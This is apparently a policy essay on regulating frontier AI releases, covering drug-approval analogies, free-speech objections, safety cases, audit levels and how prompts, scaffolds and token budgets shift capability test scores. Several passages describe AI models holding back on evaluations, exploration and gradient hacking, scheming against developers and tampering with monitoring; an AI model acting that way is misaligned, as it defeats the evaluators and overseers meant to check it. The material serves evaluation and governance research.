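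Even drug companies do not always finish the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Some of those studies may have needed more time, but the companies already had their approvals. This is a reason to be wary of letting AI developers release a model first and test it properly later.

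### What counts as one product

A conventional drug is a molecule with a known structure. An AI product is harder to define because fine-tuning and new scaffolds keep changing what the model can do. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

The earlier working paper *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) uses low-rank adaptation as an example. This kind of fine-tuning takes little compute because it trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If every adaptation counts as a new product, the regulator will have too many to examine and will miss some dangerous ones. If the definition of a new product is too narrow, a dangerous adaptation may escape review. Models may also learn to build other models, which would add more products.

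The definition also matters for statistics. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Suppose 10,000 people use an AI model and it gives 100 of them dangerous help, a rate of 1 percent. If 9,000 used the original model, 1,000 used a fine-tuned version, and all 100 cases came from the second group, the true rates are zero and 10 percent, and the pooled rate describes neither version. A regulator who knew which version each person used could separate the groups, but with thousands of versions, most groups would be too small to reveal much.

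This problem is much less serious for tests before release, because developers can copy weights exactly and testers can use the same model, scaffold and settings in every attempt. In that respect, the product is more uniform than the one in a drug trial. Pooling results becomes difficult when regulators try to learn from use after release or apply one version's results to another. Drug law has rules for changed products, but those rules depend on knowing which changes matter.

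Carpenter suggests a partial solution, which is to agree on a standard set of evaluations, adapt it to new variants, and look separately for risks that the set doesn't cover. The regulator could then check whether a variant behaves differently, so it would have less need to decide in the abstract whether the variant is a new product.

### Risks that nobody has counted

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They consider defining the product a smaller problem.

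Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers can detect liver damage, count the cases, and estimate how many patients will need a transplant or die. Carpenter illustrates what such an estimate requires with a simple model from insurance:

X(*t*) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(*t*)

Here X(*t*) is the total harm up to time *t*, N(*t*) is the number of harmful events by then, and each Y is the harm from one event. To use the model, a regulator has to know roughly how often the events happen and how much harm they tend to do. Researchers have data on both for liver damage, but almost none for an AI model that helps cause a pandemic or takes over a power grid.

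Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that certifying a language model as "safe" would give people a false sense of security. Lyons reasons that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a model's behavior emerges from billions of parameters across a nearly infinite range of inputs. Developers can't even eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

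The best reply is that a capability evaluation has a narrower purpose. Testers can find out whether a model can take over a simulated network without knowing how likely a real attack is. Lyons also praises Anthropic for holding back Claude Mythos Preview after its own tests showed what the model could do. If a voluntary test can justify that decision, a required test can be informative too. But this reply only covers threats that someone has thought to test for.

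Some useful tests don't need a large sample of identical products. Carpenter compares red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to a financial stress test, which is used to find the conditions under which a bank would fail. However, Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a financial product is released, so lawmakers would have to work out for themselves what result should stop a model's release.

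### What experience could repair

Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this "should be construed as an impossibility result". The conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but better tests, new policies or changes in the industry could create them. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it could not block new ones before they went on sale.

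Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn from lighter rules what a stricter system would need. If developers had to register their models and report incidents, the government could learn how much useful evidence this produces and whether the reports reveal patterns of harm. It could also count the violations it discovers. Carpenter notes that this count would be only a minimum, but it would still be useful for setting policy.

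Research could also help by finding a quick test that reliably predicts a dangerous ability. The drug equivalent is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Tumor growth, for instance, can stand in for survival. The FDA now approves some drugs based on surrogate endpoints.

Foreign developers may be harder to deal with, because a model built under weak rules abroad can spread everywhere. Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination would matter far more for AI than for medicines. Weak rules don't always prevail, though, since European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and became stricter over time. The main drawback of learning by experience is that the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge.

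### What approval would cost

Market liberals opposed an FDA for AI well before Hassett's remark. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) warned of "technological stagnation". A later paper by the same authors, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, asks what "proven safe" would mean, who would define it and how long the proof would take. It argues that a pill has a specific use, while an AI model has an infinite number of safe uses and some dangerous ones. AI Now Institute, on the other side of the debate, makes the related point in *Lessons from the FDA Model* that companies that make general-purpose AI seldom make specific claims that anyone could test.

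Critics of the analogy are right that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe for every use, but no drug is safe for every use either. A drug's label limits the safety claim to particular uses. An AI standard could similarly cover only whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing with particular tools and a particular budget. The critics have a good objection to Hassett's phrase, but it doesn't rule out this kind of standard.

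The essay also argues that approval would delay useful products. The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for approving a bad drug, but hardly anyone notices the people who die while a good one is under review. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months.

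Those 10 to 15 years include inventing the drug and running the trials. Carpenter and Ezell say the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Many AI evaluations need no human subjects and can run in days or weeks, so the delay could be much shorter. It would still be a real drawback, especially if a small agency had a queue of models to review.

Another worry is that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than startups can. Lyons notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lawmakers could exempt small developers. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, so the concentration that market liberals fear might also make the system easier to run.

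Finally, a government can use a veto over AI models for political ends. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, asks how Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could easily have delayed all of the company's frontier models. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects an approval agency to punish companies that politicians dislike.

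Londoño nevertheless thinks the current informal system may be worse. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June because the export controls barred foreign nationals from using it even inside the United States, and that ban was too hard to enforce. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Under an FDA-style process, it would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. Londoño still opposes such a process, but wants Congress to set clear rules that cover only significant risks. Those rules could include a written standard for evaluations.

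### Whether a license to release a model restricts speech

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before someone may speak. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech would probably be a prior restraint. Castro likewise compares AI models to publishing, where the law punishes fraud or defamation afterwards without requiring approval in advance.

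Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, offers two legal grounds for protecting what models produce: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. An article in Lawfare goes further and treats language models themselves as "pure speech". Laws restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, though the article says some regulation would survive.

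The usual reply is that a release rule restricts a model's weights, which are not much like speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to one another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that such a law would regulate weights for the dangerous things they enable, not for any message. Salib argues in a law review article that AI outputs get only the weaker protection that applies to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

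Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably allow approval regulation as an "administrative prior restraint". Such licensing schemes need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. Mark and Scher see slow agency procedure as the larger obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing law either way. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects a pending federal appeal to clarify some of the limits, but that case concerns penalties for software that makes fake nude images, not testing before release.

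### Which objections apply to the test itself

Prior restraint, political abuse and most of the delay come from the veto, so they would be problems even if AI evaluations were perfect. A law that required tests without a veto would largely avoid them. Such a law would still impose some costs, and a duty to publish results could raise a lesser free-speech question.

Castro opposes approval but wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models. The AI Now Institute (2024), which favors tougher regulation, thinks FDA-style documentation requirements alone would be a major improvement. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use models internally, which barriers to release would not fix. Her point is a good reason to test models earlier, but it isn't evidence that the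 tests are unreliable.

Changing products and unmeasured risks raise a different objection, because they could make a result misleading whether or not anyone has a veto. No test covers a threat that nobody has imagined. For the threats that testers do examine, the case against a fixed evaluation standard depends on three factual questions: how often modest improvements in prompts, tools or computing budget let a model succeed at a task it had failed, whether models can underperform on purpose without testers noticing, and how often fine-tuning or a new scaffold adds dangerous abilities.

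## The case for regulating the argument instead of the test

A developer who reports that a model failed a test for dangerous abilities is assuming that the testers tried hard enough, that the model did not hold back, and that no one will change the model later. A third group of writers would have the law regulate these assumptions. A developer could choose its own tests, but it would have to write down what must be true for the results to mean anything, give evidence for each point, and let outsiders challenge the reasoning.

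Engineers call a document like this a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed.

### The assumptions behind a passing result

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the most explicit proposal for AI. When a model fails its proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for a real harm, the developer infers that the model is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart say this inference rests on three assumptions.

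The testers must have thought of every relevant threat. For misuse, this means every threat malicious people would think of. That may be achievable with expert help, although a government's hackers would be hard to match. A model acting on its own is a bigger problem, because it may notice a way to cause harm that no human has considered.

The proxy tasks must also be valid, meaning that a model that fails them could not do the real task. They are not valid if the model could cause the same harm another way. A model that can't find flaws in software might still write a message that persuades an employee to give up a password. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could defend their proxies for misuse if they understood the threat as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could defend proxies for a model acting alone, which may not approach the task as a human would.

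Finally, the testers must have elicited the model's abilities adequately. For misuse, they can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For autonomous harm, there is no human attacker to outdo, so the testers have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could show that the testers had done this.

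Developers also use tests of today's models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart find seven assumptions in this kind of forecast:

1. The testers have considered every threat the next model could pose. This may become defensible for misuse, but not for autonomous harm.
2. The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities, which is as hard to show as it is for existing models.
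3. A model can't gain the dangerous ability without first gaining the precursor. This sounds plausible in some cases, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a hidden back door, but nobody can establish it rigorously.
4. The testers have fully elicited the precursor abilities.
5. Enough training separates the precursor from the dangerous ability for testers to notice the warning. No method can predict the size of this gap, or whether there will be one.
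6. The testers are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and better algorithms as well as computing power. This may be feasible if developers have to report honestly.
7. The forecasts are accurate. Forecasters have no track record yet, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

Under their proposal, developers would publish these assumptions with a justification for each, except where publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

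Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a strict version of this rule would halt work on any system dangerous enough to depend on them. They accept that result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, similarly argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) that known methods will struggle to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. But a legislature could require the declarations without halting work. Barnett and Thiergart themselves want developers to keep running tests whose assumptions can't be justified, as long as nobody cites the results as proof of safety.

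### What people could get from a model and what it might do itself

The difference between misuse and autonomous harm matters most for elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes a kind of elicitation for each. Human-bounding elicitation, which addresses misuse, sets an upper limit on what a person could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. Generalization-bounding elicitation, which addresses autonomous harm, sets an upper limit on what the model might do when real use brings out behavior that the test did not.

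A developer sets the human ceiling by hiring a red team to stand in for the attackers. This works if the red team is more capable than the people it represents. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists. If these contractors can't get the model to do something, the terrorists probably can't either.

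The same test can fail completely as a ceiling on the model's own behavior. Suppose the model recognizes tests and holds back in them. Another hundred contractors would make little difference, because the model would hold back from them too. The developer needs to know how the model's behavior changes between the test and real use, and comparing the skills of two groups of people does not answer that. (A model that held back only from testers would also weaken the ceiling on misuse, so an evaluation may need both kinds of elicitation.)

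Redwood suggests fine-tuning the model on some dangerous tasks so that it stops holding back, then testing it on others. This can also fail. If a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five, the model might hold back only on the task that matters most, such as colluding with another AI. If that task is one of the five used for testing, the training may not have affected the holding back at all.

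Even the human ceiling goes out of date, because methods improve and no red team can stand in for everyone who will study a model over the next few years. A developer can repeat the test and respond to what it finds if it keeps the model on its own secure servers, but it can't take back the weights once it has released them.

Redwood's distinction builds on one in Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), which sorts evaluations by what testers must believe to trust them. When testers give a model a task without training it first, as in most evaluations at the time, they must believe that the model is not gaming the test. If they first train it on the task by rewarding successful attempts, the model can hide an ability by never making a successful attempt, which leaves nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking.

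Testers can avoid exploration hacking by fine-tuning the model on worked examples from the same pool as the test questions. They must then assume that the model isn't gradient hacking, which means manipulating how training changes it. Hubinger expected gradient hacking to be so difficult that such tests would stay reliable until models were well beyond human ability, unless a model could edit its own weights or record commitments in a database. The last category is evaluation by understanding the model's internal workings. Hubinger wrote only question marks for its key assumption, because nobody knew how to measure that understanding reliably.

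Redwood is more worried about "boring failures" of fine-tuning. For instance, the developer may not be able to afford enough worked examples, or a model may do worse by copying people than by working in its own way. Which of them is right is an empirical question, but Hubinger's warning to lawmakers against entrenching tests that only prompt a model holds either way, because those tests require the most trust in the model.

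### Four levels of audit

Declared assumptions are useful only if someone checks them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, because an auditor who tests one well-behaved product may miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much an auditor verified and how much they took on trust.

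| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an interface, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, logs, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
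| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

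An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word about anything outside the tests, while an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be lying and has the resources to do it well. At that level, several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts, inspectors take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and employees can earn bounties for reporting secret computing. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty.

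They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At every level, the auditor would state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding would lapse when a key condition failed.

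The higher levels mostly protect against a dishonest company and help less with gaps in the science. If nobody has a reliable way to tell that a model is holding back, an honest company and a well-equipped auditor can both miss it.

### One claim written out

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The following example adapts their template. A developer plans to offer a model through its own servers and makes this claim:

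*Even without safeguards, the model cannot help a technical person with no security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could.*

The testers use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The model scores below the level of an apprentice. For that score to support the claim, seven assumptions have to hold:

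| Assumption | Evidence the developer could offer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest ways to carry out the attack | Threat research, reviewed by a national cybersecurity agency | Governments keep some methods secret |
| A model that fails the exercises could not help with a real attack | Expert opinion; studies comparing exercises with real attacks | The developer may have picked tasks the model is bad at |
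| The passing score separates apprentices from untrained people | Scores of both groups using only internet search | Volunteers lack a real attacker's motives |
| The test setup covers the ways attackers would use the model | Tests of the model alone and of people working with it | A skilled user may build a better agent |
| The testers elicited at least as much as attackers could | Repeated rounds of prompting, tools and fine-tuning, until gains level off | Attackers may have better training data |
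| The model did not hold back | Fine-tuning on the task; performance in line with earlier models | Fine-tuning may not bring out a hidden skill |
| The model in use stays close enough to the one tested | Version records; a list of changes that require a new test | A small update may matter more than anyone expected |

Goemans and colleagues cover most of these points. The assumption about later changes follows *Safety cases for frontier AI*, in which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) ask developers to say in advance which changes would require a new argument.

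If the seven assumptions are independent and the developer is 90 percent sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a seven-part fragment of the same template and found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 percent in each part. These figures measure how well the argument supports the claim, not the probability that the model is safe, since a model can be harmless even if its testers did a poor job.

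The weakest step in this argument is probably the assumption that a model that fails the exercises could not help with a real attack. The developer controls the model and can give its testers better access than any customer gets, so it has a decent case that its elicitation is adequate. But an untrained attacker may need help that the exercises don't measure, such as an explanation of a stolen manual. A human uplift study, in which untrained people attempt a realistic attack, would be better evidence, though such studies are expensive and hard to design. If the developer released the weights instead, the claim about elicitation would become the weakest step, because attackers could fine-tune the model themselves and wait for better elicitation methods.

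An outside review of a real safety case found a similar problem with its tests. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found the tests moderately good evidence that the model could not reliably do the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked those abilities in actual use.

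Claude Mythos Preview has taken over a simulated company network by itself, so developers of the strongest models could no longer make the claim in this example. They would have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model can be trusted. Those arguments are harder to support, but a law that regulates arguments could accommodate them. A law built around a test of ability would provide little further guidance once the model had shown that ability.

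### Certainty for firms and judges

A company knows when it has passed a named test, but if it has to "justify" an assumption, it may not learn what counts as adequate justification until the regulator refuses, and a judge reviewing the refusal has few criteria to apply. Buhl and colleagues concede that specific rules are easier to enforce consistently, often cost less to follow, and give firms more legal certainty. They still favor safety cases for the most advanced models, because experts don't know which precise rules would make those models safe. They also expect that the few developers involved can afford the cost.

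The law could reduce the uncertainty by specifying the questions developers must answer without prescribing the answers. As with the precise and vague requirements in *Hynson*, a regulator could reject at once a filing that does not name the model version or address sandbagging, and hold hearings only on whether a filing addresses sandbagging well enough. After an accident, a written list of assumptions could also help determine whether the developer was negligent.

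Buhl and colleagues would gradually replace safety cases with precise rules for older kinds of model, as regulators learn what works. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the value of a safety case lies in fitting the argument to the system. Their objection is strong for a new model that nobody understands well, but weaker for a familiar design, where firms gain more from certainty and regulators lose less by giving up flexibility.

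### Whether the best writer wins

A safety case can also be a polished document that nobody uses to find problems, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry severely criticized the plane's safety case and found that many of those involved had assumed the plane was safe anyway.

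*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes Greenblatt's worry that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that calling the document a risk report would hardly change what people wrote. The reader is probably right, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to argue that it is safe, whatever the document is called. The company has the same reason to choose an easy test, but a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

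The DeepMind review shows how this can work. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage was an accident, but it showed that a single change can do enormous damage without stealth. The reviewers also noted that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

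Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party routinely write a "risk case" against the developer's argument. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, so the idea has no record of success to draw on.

AI makes the advocacy problem worse, because a model can now write a coherent safety case that no one at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by some of the DeepMind reviewers, proposes that the person who approves a release sign a statement of what they do and don't understand. That person would also have to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would happen if conditions changed. The proposal includes tests of this understanding, but nobody has yet tried them on real decision-makers.

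### Whether a regulator could judge the argument

A regulator that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would be better off with a simple test. Buhl and colleagues call a capable reviewer essential and advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until they have such a reviewer.

The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in all, with little help from the company. Working full time, they could have finished in about three weeks, which is short enough to fit between model releases. But their review was only a first response to one argument about one kind of risk. They did not have DeepMind's supporting safety analyses, and a real approval would involve several rounds of questions and answers. CAISI's small staff would struggle to do this for every major model and every serious threat.

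Private reviewers, including licensed ones of the kind the FRONTIER Act envisages, could do some of the work. A regulator could also gain practice by collecting safety cases before it has any power to block a release. It would still need people who know how much a model's score can rise with better prompts, better tools and larger computing budgets, because without them it could not judge a developer's claim of adequate elicitation.

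## How much test scores depend on the testers' effort

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. If testers rarely missed abilities that a model had, regulators could treat a test score much as the FDA treats a trial result. Researchers have measured how scores move when testers change the prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the model's training or the computing budget. Some of these changes make almost no difference, while others let a model solve tasks it had always failed.

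Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of the gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques and estimated how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to match the improvement from each one. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still cited this range in July 2025, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The range is a poor guide to current models because developers now train many of these techniques, such as reasoning step by step and using tools, into the models.

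### Prompts, scaffolds, attempts and training

The simplest way to underestimate a model is to give it bad instructions. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites a bug that cuts off part of the task description. A model may also refuse on ethical grounds, or hand in an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The effect of wording alone is hard to measure because testers usually change prompts and tools together. But in an experiment from the same year, METR found that two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than its own very basic one, although all three ran on the same model. It concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily worsen performance by accident.

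*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark whose questions require a model to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Five models each tried 139 questions three times with each scaffold. One scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model thinks, acts and reads the result. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The last required the model to write a full plan before using any tools.

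On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Part of the effect may come from the tools, since the ReAct version had a different way of browsing the web and no text editor. All five models also ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

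Starace also cites a larger effect that Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high elicitation.

Tuning a scaffold for a particular model does not always raise the model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding tools, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It compares them by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold 50.7 percent of the time, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold only 14.5 percent of the time. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a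 run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply.

These results suggest that replacing a poor setup with a competent one raises scores the most, and that refining a competent setup often adds little. But what counts as competent depends on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard on which 18 models ran under various scaffolds. On GAIA, the same change of scaffold improved some models' scores and lowered others'. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost. All these comparisons depend on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. A law that prescribed a single standard scaffold would make some models look safer than others only because the scaffold suited them less well.

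Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. In AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, letting models submit more than one answer in a run raised average success by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The gain on the exam was 25.2 points when the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it was not told.

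Testers should therefore ask what feedback a real attacker would get. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may get ten different answers and have no way to tell which is correct.

The researchers also split a fixed token budget across ten runs and counted a question as solved if any run solved it. Success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7 to 60.6 percent. On FrontierMath it rose by less than 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

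The evidence on training is older and less direct. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, using the same basic scaffold. The raw model succeeded 5 percent of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and hold conversations succeeded 30 percent of the time. METR's own improvements to prompts, tools and the choice of actions added another 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training was general, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on one dangerous task. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and thought it might have got much stronger results with full access to the weights. Outside testers often lack that access too, but someone who stole the weights would have it.

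### Computing budget as a dose

A drug's label can name a maximum dose partly because, beyond some point, taking more adds little benefit. The equivalent for a capability evaluation would be an amount of computation beyond which the model's performance stops improving. If every dangerous task had such a limit, testers could run the model at that limit and know that an attacker would gain nothing by using more.

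AISI and the security company Irregular looked for such a limit in hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with software that let the model keep track of its earlier work. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models could not do those tasks.

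AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. The number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued for three more doublings, to 400 million tokens, the model would succeed about 46 percent of the time. The gains must eventually level off because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, but a test that stops at 50 million tokens can't show where.

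These budgets are not expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

A later AISI report, *More compute, more capability*, explains why tests with small token budgets miss the most worrying tasks. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that would take a person about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

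The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in these task lengths was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget.

Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers took the budget that testers typically allow on each of five benchmarks and raised it:

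| Benchmark | Change in token budget | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
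| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens did raise performance on these benchmarks by about 25 percent. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because it comes from only 12 problems. HealthBench is the only clear case where increasing the budget eventually stopped helping, at least with this scaffold.

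On AISI's set of 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The researchers set a low bar for "still improving", which was that over the last doubling of the token budget, the score had to be rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The Last Ones has 32 steps and each model made five attempts, so one extra step in one attempt would have been enough to meet that bar. The result for the short exercises is more convincing because it covers many more tasks and every model.

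Claude Mythos Preview was one of the two models whose scores leveled off on The Last Ones. The first version AISI tested was still improving at that limit, but the newer version leveled off after completing most of the steps. A model can apparently get good enough at a particular test that more effort from the testers no longer raises its score.

Other researchers have found smaller gains from extra computing. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every release period it covers. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. This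 can't fully explain the difference, because models can also run code in METR's software tasks.

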